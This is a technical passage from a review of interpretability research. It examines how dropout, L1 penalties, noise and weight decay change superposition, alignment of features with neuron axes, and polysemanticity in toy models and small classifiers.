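In a blog post, a machine-learning practitioner tested for this effect in the ReLU-output model, using two hidden neurons and equally important features. The practitioner trained many copies of the model and recorded the direction of the longest feature vector in each. Without dropout, these directions were spread evenly around the circle, as the model's rotation symmetry predicts.

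When features were sparse, each present 20 percent of the time, their directions avoided the axes at low dropout rates and clustered on them at rates above about 50 percent. Models with more hidden neurons also aligned with the axes when features were sparse and dropout was above that rate. The effect was much weaker or absent when features were dense. The evidence is a set of plots, with no numerical measure of alignment.

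The post does not explain why the effect is weak with dense features, but the linear calculation roughly predicts it. A model with dense features of equal importance gains little from superposition, and it can store two of them at equal strength in perpendicular directions. The output ReLU then has little effect, and every rotation has the same penalty.

Why features avoid the axes at low dropout rates is harder to explain. The pressure for equal row norms may dominate there. Even when features have equal importance, a layer may store them unevenly, with an opposite pair along one axis and a single feature along the other. The squared row norms are then 2 and 1, and rotating the features by 45 degrees lowers the sum of the fourth powers of the row norms from 5 to 4.5. At low rates, the benefit of this rotation grows in proportion to p, while the advantage of the axes in the four-feature example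 grows in proportion to p². Features might therefore leave the axes at low rates and return to them at higher ones. This is a conjecture, because the linear formula is only a rough approximation when the output has a ReLU, and the network could also switch to another arrangement of directions.

*Superposition and Dropout*, a report from a research hackathon, describes a similar experiment with five features of decreasing importance and two hidden neurons. Under heavy dropout, the features aligned with the neurons, and the model never stored more than two opposite pairs, even at a sparsity where the model without dropout arranged all five features in a pentagon. Reconstruction was worse than without dropout, and more training did not close the gap. A dropout rate of 0.15 gave intermediate performance and superposition. Unequal importance tends to produce features of unequal strength, which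 the linear penalty would push off the axes. The alignment is therefore further evidence that the output ReLU matters.

*Superposition and Dropout* explains the alignment by the probability that dropout leaves a feature intact, which is (1 − p)ⁿ for a feature spread over n neurons at dropout rate p. At a rate of 0.5, that is 50 percent for one neuron and 25 percent for two. But this counts any disturbance as a failure, although a feature spread over two neurons often survives in part, since the chance of losing both at that rate is only 25 percent. The explanation also implies that one neuron per feature is best at every dropout rate, so it cannot explain why features avoided the neuron axes at low rates in the other experiment.

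### Alignment measured by kurtosis

A reader of the blog post also measured the kurtosis of the activations and found that it rose with the dropout rate. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher for a distribution with more extreme values. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) introduced it as a test for a privileged basis in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. If activations follow the same bell curve in every direction, each neuron has a kurtosis of 3, so a higher value suggests that some axes are special.

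This measure is less reliable in the toy model, where sparse features produce extreme values in any basis. Suppose each feature is present 20 percent of the time, at a strength drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Four features stored as two opposite pairs on the axes give each neuron a kurtosis of 5.2, and rotating them by 45 degrees lowers it to 4.1. If the layer stores only two features, the kurtosis is 7.4 on the axes and 5.2 after the rotation. A rise from 4.1 to 5.2 could mean that all four features have moved onto the axes, or that two have disappeared and the other two are still off the axes. *Superposition and Dropout* found that dropout reduces the number of features stored in this model, so the second explanation is plausible. Comparing the kurtosis before and after a random rotation of the same trained layer would distinguish the two explanations.

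### Aligned neurons can still be polysemantic

A feature that lies exactly on a neuron's axis can share that neuron with another feature of opposite sign, as in the one-neuron example from Shi and colleagues. *Incidental polysemanticity* points out that, with an output ReLU, this sharing causes no error if the two features never occur together. The opposite pairs in *Superposition and Dropout* fit this description, so each neuron there can carry two features. These neurons are still polysemantic, but less so than in a rotated code, where each neuron would respond to all four features.

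Other kinds of noise can also concentrate features on single neurons. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found that training networks to handle random noise produced neurons that fire rarely and specialize in features with high variance. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) found that noise can leave several features on one neuron even when the layer has enough neurons to separate them. This can happen when a neuron's initial weights overlap by chance with two unrelated features and training strengthens both overlaps. Alignment therefore limits how many neurons each feature uses, but does not guarantee that each neuron represents only one feature.

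### Single-class neurons in small classifiers

In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) counted neurons that each identify one class. Their networks had one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons, whose activations lie between 0 and 1, and classified 500 artificial patterns of 500 bits each into ten classes. Each class had its own block of 50 bits, which were always 1 for its members. The other bits were random, and a third of them were 1s. All the networks learned to classify the patterns perfectly.

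The count is unusually strict. A neuron qualified as a local code only if a gap of more than 0.05 separated its activations for every member of one class from its activations for every other pattern. The neuron could be more or less active for its class. Each class's output was a 50-bit pattern, half of it 1s, so that single-class neurons in the hidden layer would not simply mirror single-class outputs.

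Gale and colleagues trained more than 200 networks at each dropout rate.

| Dropout rate | Networks | Mean number of local codes | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 220 | 18.4 | 4.6 | 8–34 |
| 20% | 310 | 16.1 | 4.2 | 4–29 |
| 50% | 260 | 20.7 | 5.0 | 7–41 |
| 70% | 250 | 34.5 | 8.1 | 15–57 |
| 90% | 250 | 73.8 | 24.5 | 0–125 |

They describe this as a rough increase, but the decrease at 20 percent is unlikely to be chance. The difference from zero dropout is 2.3, with a standard error of only about 0.4 because there are so many networks. The increase at 50 percent is about as large and as unlikely to be chance. Both are much smaller than the changes at 70 and 90 percent.

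Gale and colleagues suggest that local codes protect a network against noise. At a dropout rate of 20 percent, a fully distributed code loses a fifth of its information at every training step. A local code loses everything 20 percent of the time and is otherwise unaffected, and duplicates can cover for those losses. With only ten classes, 73.8 local codes means more than seven per class on average, so the networks had duplicates. Morcos and colleagues proposed this kind of redundancy, and the strict criterion gives better evidence for it than their removal curves do.

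But duplicates cannot account for all of the networks' robustness. If each class had the average number of copies, dropout would remove all of a class's copies about 7 percent of the time at a dropout rate of 20 percent, 24 percent of the time at a rate of 50 percent, and 46 percent of the time at a rate of 90 percent. Keeping the risk at 7 percent at the highest rate would take about 25 copies per class. The other hidden neurons must therefore carry useful information too. The count of local codes doesn't show how many classes each of those neurons responds to, so more local codes in a layer need not mean fewer features on its remaining neurons.

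Part of the increase could also come from the 0.05 cutoff. In their other experiments, longer training produced more local codes, probably because neurons that were already nearly selective passed the cutoff. Dropout could have a similar effect if it widens the gaps between classes. A histogram of gap sizes at each dropout rate would show whether the number of specialized neurons had grown or existing ones had become more selective.

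The number of local codes also depended on the task. It fell when Gale and colleagues randomly changed some of the shared bits to 0, reaching zero at about 40 percent. It also fell greatly when each class had its own output neuron, as in most image classifiers. They concluded that local codes are very unlikely in the penultimate layer of a deep network. Dropout did make neurons in that layer clearer and more class-specific in the VGG-13 networks discussed earlier, but a neuron can score well on the measures used there without separating a class perfectly.

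### What the two patterns have in common

In both experiments, low dropout rates move features away from single neurons, and high rates move them towards single neurons. The effect reverses at similar dropout rates, around 50 percent in the toy model and between 20 and 50 percent in the classifiers, even though the networks are very different.

The toy model's hidden layer is linear, so only dropout distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. The classifiers, by contrast, have a nonlinearity at every hidden neuron, which also distinguishes the axes. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) showed how much these axes can matter. They rotated the inputs to the ReLUs of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, froze the rotated layers and retrained the layers above. Accuracy dropped about as much as if the frozen layers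 had never been trained. So in the classifiers, dropout probably strengthens or weakens an existing preference for certain axes.

The networks also differ in how much room they have for copies of a feature. The classifiers had far more hidden neurons than classes, and high dropout rates led many neurons to represent the same class. The two-neuron toy model has more features than neurons, so it has little room for copies. Its features line up with neurons because each one concentrates on a single neuron, even though dropping that neuron removes the feature completely.

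This difference makes a shared explanation less likely. The crossover between mixtures and copies, at a dropout rate of one third in the four-neuron example, resembles the pattern in the classifiers, where duplicates became more common at high rates. The crossover depends on a decoder that can adapt to whichever neurons survive, and it does not apply to a layer with no spare neurons. For the toy model, the default guess from the output bias is a more likely explanation. Neither explanation has been tested directly. Removing the output bias from the toy model, or recording local codes at many more dropout rates and layer widths, would be a simple first test.

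The strongest alignment also occurs at dropout rates that engineers rarely use. Gale and colleagues give 20 to 50 percent as the usual range and note that higher rates slow training. Liu, Bauer and Manning report in *Drop Dropout on Single Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that large language models do not use dropout at all. Within the usual range, the mean number of local codes differed by no more than about two and a half from its value without dropout, and sparse features in the toy model either avoided the axes or were only beginning to line up with them. The image-classifier experiments used rates in this range, 50 percent in AlexNet's conv5 and 40 percent in VGG-13, so a small difference in architecture or task could plausibly determine which way dropout moves their features.

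## How dropout changes the number of features a layer stores

Turning features towards or away from the neuron axes changes how many neurons are polysemantic, but not how many features the layer stores. Dropout can also change the number of stored features. In toy models and in small networks trained on a logic task, it usually reduced that number, and so reduced superposition. The common explanation is that dropout makes a layer store its features redundantly, leaving less room for others. This probably explains some of the loss, but the clearest toy-model result needs a different explanation, and one popular measure exaggerates the effect.

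### Redundancy takes up room

The feature capacity of Scherlis and colleagues, the fraction of a dimension that a feature gets, shows how a layer divides its room. If Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, its capacity is

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Capacity is 1 for a feature whose direction overlaps with no other, and they set it to 0 for a feature that the layer does not represent. If features are independent and have equal variance, it is also the share of a feature's variance that a reading along its own direction explains.

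The capacities of the features in a layer cannot add up to more than its number of neurons. In a layer of two neurons, four features arranged in two opposite pairs each have a capacity of 1/2, and five features arranged in a pentagon each have a capacity of 2/5. Both totals are 2, so adding the fifth feature reduces the capacity of each of the other four by 1/10.

Shi and colleagues give a tighter limit, the rank of the weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions the layer uses. Redundancy lowers the rank. If 12 neurons form six identical pairs, the rank is at most six, so at most six features can have a full dimension each. The same limit applies if the 12 neurons hold 12 different mixtures of six values.

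The features a layer leaves out should be the least useful ones. Scherlis and colleagues show that, when the loss is at its minimum, all features that share dimensions would benefit equally from a little more capacity. A feature gets a whole dimension if its benefit from more capacity stays above that shared level however much capacity it already has, and it gets none if its benefit never reaches that level.

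They solve this exactly for a small network whose neurons square their inputs. Suppose it has two neurons and five features with importances of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and each feature has a kurtosis of 9, which is typical of a feature present about 20 percent of the time. Their formula gives capacities of 0.86, 0.62, 0.38, 0.14 and 0. If the two neurons must be copies of each other, the rank is 1 and the capacities become 0.50, 0.33, 0.17, 0 and 0. Every stored feature loses capacity, and the fourth is no longer stored.

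Networks without enough capacity for every feature leave some out. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained the ReLU-output toy model, without dropout, to store 32 features in eight neurons. Each feature was 10 percent less important than the one before. The model left out the ten least important features and represented the other 22 well.

### Narrow layers lose more

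The capacity argument takes it for granted that dropout produces redundancy. The formula that Mianjy and colleagues derived for a linear autoencoder needs no such assumption. The amount that dropout subtracts from every feature's strength, removing the weakest features, depends on the width of the layer. With r neurons, k surviving features whose original strengths add up to s, and λ = p/(1 − p), it is

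t = λs / (r + λk)

A wider layer divides the same penalty among more neurons, so t is smaller. The table applies the formula to ten features with strengths from 1 down to 0.1 in steps of 0.1.

| Neurons | Features kept at p = 0.2 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 40 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Without dropout, even the narrowest of these layers would keep all ten. *Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization* (2017) finds a similar effect when a matrix is split into two factors. Randomly dropping columns of the factors favors solutions that shrink all the singular values (the strengths of the matrix's independent components) and set the smallest to zero.

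For nonlinear networks, the evidence is about neurons rather than features. Zhang and Xu counted the distinct neurons in a layer, treating neurons as the same if their input weights pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.95). In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the proportion of distinct neurons tended to be lower with dropout. By contrast, the neurons of a small network did not cluster noticeably when Zhang and Xu trained it on batches of only two examples, which also adds a lot of noise to each training step. A layer with fewer distinct neurons does not necessarily store fewer features, because several features can share a neuron.

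### Why the pentagon disappears

In the hackathon experiment with five features and two neurons, the model with dropout stopped at two opposite pairs, while the model without dropout went on to form a pentagon. The feature lost with dropout was the least important one, as the capacity argument would lead us to expect, but the model did not use the freed capacity for redundancy. Each of the four remaining features lay on a single neuron, with no backup, and its capacity rose from 2/5 to 1/2.

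The hackathon report explains both the reduced superposition and the alignment by the probability (1 − p)ⁿ that dropout, at rate p, leaves all n of a feature's neurons untouched. But a feature can still be read when dropout removes some of its neurons. If the feature is spread evenly over n neurons, its reading is correct on average, with variance p/(1 − p) divided by n. At a dropout rate of 0.4, spreading the feature over five neurons instead of one lowers the variance from 0.67 to 0.13.

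The cost of spreading falls on the other features. When dropout removes a neuron, it disturbs the reading of every feature that uses that neuron. For a linear decoder, if all neurons have equal weight norms and a single feature is present, with a direction of length 1, the squared error that dropout adds across all the outputs is

p/(1 − p) · ‖W‖²/m

where m is the number of neurons. Spreading the features out does not change this total, but storing more of them raises it, because ‖W‖²/m is the number of features per neuron when every direction has length 1. At a dropout rate of 0.4, the added error is 1.33 for two opposite pairs and 1.67 for a pentagon.

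The toy model's output ReLU removes some of this error, and its bias can provide a default output, so the exact comparison is different. Suppose each input contains one of five equally important features at strength 1. The table gives the expected squared error for a regular pentagon with one bias for all outputs, and for two pairs on the axes with a constant output for the fifth feature. Both use the lengths and biases that minimize the error.

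| Dropout rate | Pentagon | Two opposite pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The pairs become the better arrangement at a dropout rate between 0.3 and 0.4. In the hackathon experiment the features differed in importance, so giving up the least important one did less harm than it does here. That difference would favor the pairs at even lower rates. The calculation covers only these two arrangements, but it shows that dropout can remove a feature without creating any redundancy.

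### Larger toy models and an exception

The hackathon experiment also included models with 20 features and five neurons. When features were sparse, the models with a dropout rate of 0.4 had less superposition than those without dropout. With dropout, superposition still increased as features became sparser, but more gradually.

Reconstruction was worse with dropout, so the models might have stored fewer features because they had learned less. But a model without dropout, trained only until it performed as badly as the one with dropout, still had much more superposition.

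This control is useful, but stopping training early can itself create the appearance of superposition. Bal trained models with 20 features and 20 neurons, enough for each feature to have its own dimension. When each feature was present 1 percent of the time, about 82 percent of the features appeared to be in superposition after 1,500 training steps, and none did after 8,000. The control model may therefore have had more superposition than it would have had after full training. But when features were sparse, the fully trained model without dropout also had more superposition than the one with dropout, so early stopping cannot explain the whole difference.

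When features were dense and differed in importance, dropout instead increased the number of features the model stored. The model weakly stored some less important features that it would have ignored without dropout, in directions that overlapped with those of the main features. The hackathon report suggests that dropout shifts part of each important feature into the output bias, which dropout cannot disturb. This would shrink the weights and reduce the interference from adding a weak feature.

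Another possible reason is that storing extra features with small weights can reduce the noise from dropout, which is proportional to a neuron's mean squared activation. Features in this model range from 0 to 1, so a neuron that stores one dense feature has a high average activation. This average carries no information but accounts for three quarters of the mean square. Adding a second feature to the neuron, with a weight one tenth as large and opposite in sign, lowers the mean square by 14 percent and causes very little interference. This noise reduction doesn't explain why the effect appeared only when features differed in importance, so it can be at most part of the answer.

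### Smaller weights can look like fewer features

Both toy-model studies also report dimensions per feature, the number of hidden neurons divided by the squared Frobenius norm of the weights. In the hackathon experiment, dropout generally raised this ratio, which would mean less superposition. The study of alignment with the neuron axes found the same general trend for equally important features. However, at low dropout rates and some sparsity levels, the ratio was lower with dropout than without it.

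Part of the rise in dimensions per feature comes from smaller weights. In the example with two opposite pairs on the axes and no output bias, the best squared length of each direction is 1 without dropout and 1 − p with it. At a dropout rate of 0.4, the squared norm of the weights falls from 4 to 2.4, and dimensions per feature rise from 0.5 to 0.83, although the layer stores the same four features in the same directions. A pentagon without dropout has 0.4 dimensions per feature. If dropout turned it into two pairs, that number would rise to 0.83, but only the increase from 0.4 to 0.5 would come from losing a feature.

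Shrinking the weights raises the ratio, so it cannot explain the lower ratios at low dropout rates. The sum of the squared weights was larger in those models, perhaps because dropout had moved the models to an arrangement that stored more features. In the hackathon experiment, the ratio was also lower with dropout when features were always present. Its report calls this result peculiar and suggests that features with intermediate lengths may distort the measure.

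Other measures can separate the number of features from the size of the weights. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) measures superposition by the squared norm of the weights per dimension, which also mixes the two, but it counts features separately as well, treating any direction shorter than 0.01 as dropped. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the participation ratio of the directions' lengths, which estimates how many features have a substantial length. This ratio does not change when all the directions shrink by the same factor, so it would be 5 for the pentagon and 4 for the two pairs at any dropout rate. Recomputing the dropout curves with it would show how much of the trend is a real loss of features.

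### Fewer effective features in a parity task

Bereska and colleagues tested dropout on a task where the network has to learn its own features, unlike the toy models, which are given theirs. Each input has 12 random bits, divided into three groups of four, and three more entries that indicate which group matters. The network has to output whether that group contains an odd number of 1s. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 16, 32, 64 or 128 neurons at dropout rates from 0 to 0.9, and estimated the number of effective features from the activations of sparse autoencoders. They repeated each setting with five random seeds and trained three autoencoders for each.

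The number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50 percent, as the dropout rate rose. Narrow networks lost features sharply, while wider ones were less sensitive. The linear formula predicts this pattern, which also fits the idea that wide layers have enough spare capacity for redundancy.

Redundancy should not by itself raise the feature count, because a feature copied to two neurons still has one direction, which one autoencoder latent can represent. Bereska and colleagues had considered that it might, but their interpretation is that redundancy used up the layer's capacity and the networks dropped their less essential features. They describe the findings as preliminary and exploratory, since they did not measure redundancy or identify which features had disappeared.

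The result is harder to interpret because accuracy fell along with the number of features. Parity depends on all four bits, and any three of them give no information about whether the number of 1s is odd. If a network cannot solve one of the three groups under dropout, none of that group's features are useful. It would then have fewer features because it failed to learn, whether or not it stored the rest redundantly. Unlike the hackathon experiment, this one had no control with matched performance.

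The count can also fall when a layer keeps all its features, because it depends on how evenly the total activation is spread across the latents. Dropout might lower the count by strengthening some features relative to others.

A lower feature count also doesn't always mean less superposition, which by their definition requires more effective features than neurons. A layer of 128 neurons may have had fewer features than neurons from the start, since the task has only 15 inputs. In that case, dropout would have reduced the number of features without reducing superposition, because the layer had none.

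### How neurons can become more mixed as superposition falls

Even if dropout does reduce superposition, neurons can become more polysemantic at the same time. Suppose that a layer of four neurons stores eight features without dropout, as an opposite pair on each neuron. Each neuron responds to two features, and the layer holds two features per neuron. With dropout, it might store only three features, f₁, f₂ and f₃, as four mixtures:

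h₁ = (f₁ + f₂ + f₃)/2

h₂ = (f₁ − f₂ − f₃)/2

h₃ = (−f₁ + f₂ − f₃)/2

h₄ = (−f₁ − f₂ + f₃)/2

The three feature directions are perpendicular, so superposition has disappeared. Any three of the neurons are enough to recover all three features if the decoder can depend on which neuron is missing. The layer stores five fewer features in exchange for this protection against losing a neuron. Every neuron also responds to three features instead of two, which makes individual neurons harder to interpret.

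This would reconcile the parity experiment with the loss of interpretable units in AlexNet's conv5, but those results come from different networks and measures. The two properties can also fall together, as they did in the toy models at high dropout rates, where features became fewer and lined up with neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how much rotation, redundancy and superposition each contribute to polysemanticity in a trained network. For dropout, a first step would be to count the effective features and the interpretable units in the same layer of networks trained with and without dropout to the same accuracy.

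## Penalties on activations and on weights

Dropout changes both the directions of features and the number of features a layer stores. Penalties in the loss come closer to changing one at a time. An L1 penalty on activations mostly affects directions, by pulling features onto the neuron axes. Weight decay mostly affects the number of features. In a toy model, stronger weight decay leaves fewer features in the layer, and the rarest disappear first. Neither penalty guarantees monosemantic neurons. An L1 penalty, for example, can leave two features on one neuron while other neurons have none.

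### What an L1 penalty costs in each direction

A feature of strength 1, with a direction of length 1, adds 1 to an L1 penalty on activations when it lies on a neuron axis and 1.41 when it lies midway between two axes. The difference can be larger in a wider layer, because a feature spread evenly over k neurons gives each an activation of 1/√k, for a total of √k, or 10 when k is 100. An L2 penalty, the sum of squared activations, is 1 in every direction, so it favors none of them.

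This calculation assumes that only one feature is present. When two are present, the L1 penalty can be lower for a code whose neurons respond to both features. For example, two features could lie on the axes or be rotated by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). When both are present at strength 1, the activations are (1, 1) on the axes and (0, 1.41) after the rotation, so the rotation reduces the penalty from 2 to 1.41. If each feature is present with probability q, independently of the other, the average penalty is 2q on the axes and 1.41(2q − q²) after the rotation. The axes have the lower average penalty only when q is below 0.59. The sparse features in most toy models are present far less often than that, but an L1 penalty would not reliably align features that are present most of the time.

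### How each feature ends up on one neuron

Lecomte and colleagues followed the effect of an L1 penalty through training in a variant of the toy model. As they explain in *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on this work, the model has n features and at least as many neurons, m, so every feature could have a neuron to itself. It has a ReLU at the output but no biases, and each training input contains exactly one feature at strength 1. If Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, the loss is

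Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁ ]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term pulls each direction towards length 1, the second pushes apart directions that overlap positively, and the third is the L1 penalty.

Without the penalty, the loss is zero whenever every direction has length 1 and no two have a positive inner product. Giving each feature its own neuron meets both conditions. So does putting two features on one neuron with weights of 1 and −1, like the opposite pairs discussed earlier. The L1 penalty is λ per feature in both arrangements, so their total loss is the same. Which one training reaches depends on the initial weights.

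Those weights are small random numbers, so at first every feature has some weight on every neuron. Ignoring interference for the moment, the size |w| of one weight of feature i changes at the rate

4(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)|w| − λ

The first part is proportional to the weight, while the penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight. Weights above the threshold λ / (4(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)) therefore grow, and those below it shrink. For example, if a feature has weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on three neurons and λ is 0.46, then ‖Wᵢ‖² is 0.77 and the threshold is 0.5. The largest weight grows, the middle one stays the same and the smallest shrinks.

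As weights disappear, the direction's length gets closer to 1, which raises the threshold and eliminates larger weights. Eventually only one weight is left, usually the one that started largest. Lecomte and colleagues calculate that the number of neurons a feature uses falls roughly as 1/(λt)², where t is training time, and reaches one when t is about 1/λ, so a weaker penalty gives the same outcome later.

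### Two features on the same neuron

Interference matters little at first because the initial directions are random, so their inner products are small and about half are negative. The pull towards length 1 is also stronger than interference as long as there are at least as many neurons as features. Interference starts to matter when two features have lost most of their weights and both still have a large weight on the same neuron.

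If two features share a neuron and their weights have the same sign, each feature causes an error in reading the other. Both weights shrink, the smaller one proportionally faster, until at least one reaches zero and that feature has to use another neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the error and both features can stay on the neuron. Lecomte and colleagues call the first case a malign collision and the second a benign collision, which produces a polysemantic neuron.

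Their frequency is easy to estimate. Any two features have their largest initial weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and those weights have opposite signs half of the time. With n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, the expected number of benign collisions is

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) ≈ n²/(4m)

By this formula, the expected number of polysemantic neurons for 256 features is 64 in a layer of 256 neurons, 16 in a layer of 1,024 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained models with 256 features across this range of widths, and the number of polysemantic neurons followed the formula fairly closely. Every weight ended up at zero or close to 1 or −1, so the L1 penalty had aligned the features completely with the axes. Reducing the expected number of polysemantic neurons to one would take about 16,000 neurons, or 64 per feature.

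They call this incidental polysemanticity because the layer has more than enough neurons for its features, and features share neurons only because of how the model happened to be initialized. The L1 penalty still makes neurons less polysemantic than they would otherwise be. Without it, the model's loss does not change under rotation, and nearly every neuron would have some weight for every feature. The penalty removes almost all of this mixing, but some remains.

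A reader commented on *Incidental polysemanticity* that the result probably depends on features never occurring together, since two features with opposite weights on one neuron cancel when both are present. The reader predicted that polysemanticity would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, if features occurred together often enough. Lecomte replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, and both agreed that the frequency of co-occurrence was worth varying.

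The prediction may not hold late in training. Suppose one of the two features gains a small weight ε on an unused neuron. This improves its reading by only ε², because the model uses the same weight to encode and to decode, while the L1 penalty rises in proportion to ε. For a small enough ε the penalty outweighs the gain, so the features stay where they are even though sharing now causes errors. The cancellation also lowers the L1 penalty, from 2λ for two features on separate neurons to zero. Occasional co-occurrence could prevent a collision early in training, while both features still have weight on several neurons, but undoing one later would be difficult.

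Polysemanticity that arises by accident during training may be removable without making the layer much wider. Lecomte and colleagues suggest duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and resuming training. They have not tested this. Under their model, each feature should end up on the copy where the noise left its weight larger. Two features would end up on different copies about half the time, so some neurons would need the procedure more than once.

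### Noise in place of the penalty

Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity, but to work as the L1 penalty does, the noise has to favor the neuron axes. Independent Gaussian noise of the same size in every neuron does not, because its distribution is the same in every direction.

By contrast, noise that adds either σ or −σ to each neuron, with equal probability, gives a lower loss when a feature lies on one axis than when it is spread equally over two neurons. For the feature on one axis, the reading is off by exactly σ in either direction, so an output bias of −σ guarantees a reading of zero whenever the feature is absent. For the spread feature, the noise in the reading is 1.41σ a quarter of the time, zero half of the time and −1.41σ otherwise, so the same bias lets through an error of 0.41σ in a quarter of cases. Once this noise draws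 features to single neurons, chance overlaps in the initial weights can again leave two of them on one neuron.

Training with noise implicitly added three terms to the loss, and these terms produced the sparse firing that Bricken and colleagues observed. Noise and sparsity penalties can thus push a layer towards similar codes, depending on the form of the noise and the nonlinearity.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

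In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, a feature represented by one neuron has a weight a that stays below 1. The pull towards length 1 balances the penalty where 4a(1 − a²) = λ. With λ = 0.1, the model outputs 0.97 for a feature of strength 1. With λ = 1, it outputs only 0.70, and when λ exceeds about 1.54, no balance exists and the feature vanishes. A weaker penalty shrinks features less but takes longer to remove them from extra neurons.

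Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found a similar trade-off in a larger model. They compressed 512 sparse features into 64 numbers with a fixed random projection, and a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons had to recover the features. Each input contained eight features on average. To test whether a neuron was monosemantic, they presented each feature alone at strength 1 and divided the neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all features. They counted it as monosemantic if this ratio exceeded 0.999.

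An L1 penalty on the activations led to more polysemantic solutions when it was too weak and worse reconstructions when it was too strong. But monosemantic neurons could form without a penalty. Networks trained without one reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, depending on the learning rate. At the highest rate in one series of runs, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, and five had two. The other four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic, with ratios above 0.9.

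The monosemantic neurons in these networks had moderately negative biases, and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. This makes sense because a ReLU neuron with a negative bias fires only when its input exceeds a threshold. A feature that matches the neuron's weights can push the input past that threshold, but small overlaps with unrelated features usually cannot.

Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried starting all the biases near −1. At that value no neuron fires and the gradient is zero, so they added a small weight decay on the biases alone, which moved them towards zero until neurons began to fire. They switched the decay off for the second half of training, so no penalty was shrinking the activations at the end. The resulting network was about as monosemantic as the best one with an L1 penalty, and its task loss was as low or slightly lower. The starting value mattered little as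 long as it was more negative than about −√ε, where ε is the frequency of each feature. When each feature is present in one of every 64 inputs, this threshold is about −0.125.

The method also needs tuning. If the biases decay too quickly, more neurons become polysemantic, and if they decay too slowly, training takes much longer. On a harder task, computing absolute values of the recovered features, a negative starting bias had to be combined with slower decay or a higher learning rate.

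These experiments give some evidence about the objection to incidental polysemanticity, because many features occur together and nearly all of them can still get their own neurons. However, the results cannot be compared directly with the collision formula, which would predict about 64 shared neurons for 512 features and 1,024 neurons, because the formula assumes that neurons can be both positive and negative. A ReLU neuron cannot represent one feature as a positive value and another as a negative one, so the benign collisions of the simpler model cannot occur. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that sharing a ReLU neuron might still be harmless if the two features never occur in the same context, because later layers could then use the context to tell them apart.

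Some polysemantic neurons were also useful. Even the most monosemantic networks of Jermyn and colleagues kept some neurons that responded to most of the features. There were 33 of these neurons when the input had 32 dimensions, 65 when it had 64 and 130 when it had 128. Together they computed a rough linear copy of the input, which adjusted the network's confidence in its reconstruction. Collisions at initialization would not produce a number that follows the input's dimension so closely.

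Networks that started with negative biases had a lower loss than the more polysemantic networks that started without them when there were more than 512 neurons, but a slightly higher loss with 256 to 512 neurons. Almost no monosemantic neurons remained when features were so common that a typical input contained about twice as many features as it had dimensions.

In the VGG-13 comparison discussed earlier, an L1 penalty raised clarity more than any other change to training, but it substantially lowered the polysemanticity score only in the network with batch normalization.

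### Penalizing mixed neurons directly

An L1 penalty depends on how active neurons are, whatever makes them active. A neuron that fires for two features, each present in 1 percent of inputs, can incur the same penalty as one that fires for a single feature present in 2 percent. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) makes this point about sparse autoencoders and proposes adding a term to their loss. For each latent, the method represents every input that activates it as a vector, called a neuron embedding, and keeps an average of these vectors. The new term is one minus the cosine similarity between this average and the current input's vector.

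The penalty term is near zero for a latent that always responds to the same feature. If a latent responds equally often to two features with perpendicular embeddings, the average embedding lies halfway between them and the term is 0.29 for both. If one feature accounts for 90 percent of the latent's activity, the term is below 0.01 for that feature and 0.89 for the other, so training strongly pushes the latent to stop responding to the rarer one. The method relies on the embeddings to measure which inputs are alike. It applies to an autoencoder trained after the original network has been trained, so it doesn't change that network's neurons.

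Class selectivity is the only measure of single neurons discussed so far that researchers have put directly into a classifier's loss. As described earlier, Leavitt and Morcos could lower selectivity a great deal with little or no drop in accuracy, while raising it reduced accuracy. The gaps in the selectivity index matter even more when training optimizes it, so these results are weak evidence that classifiers need polysemantic neurons.

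With ten classes, the monosemantic wheel detector described earlier has a selectivity of 0.64 if it responds equally to its three classes, while a polysemantic neuron that responds equally to two unrelated classes has a selectivity of 0.8. Rewarding selectivity would favor the polysemantic neuron and push the wheel detector to ignore two of its three classes. Losing detectors for shared parts could explain why accuracy fell. When selectivity is penalized instead, a network can lower it by adding more detectors for shared parts, mixing unrelated classes in each neuron, or making neurons more active overall. Leavitt and Morcos's accuracy results do not distinguish these possibilities. Scoring the same networks with Network Dissection would help, since it counts a wheel detector as interpretable.

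### Weight decay and rare features

In the toy model, weight decay can change how many features the hidden layer stores. Unlike an L1 penalty on activations, it does not push features to align with individual neurons, because no rotation of the hidden layer changes the size of the penalty.

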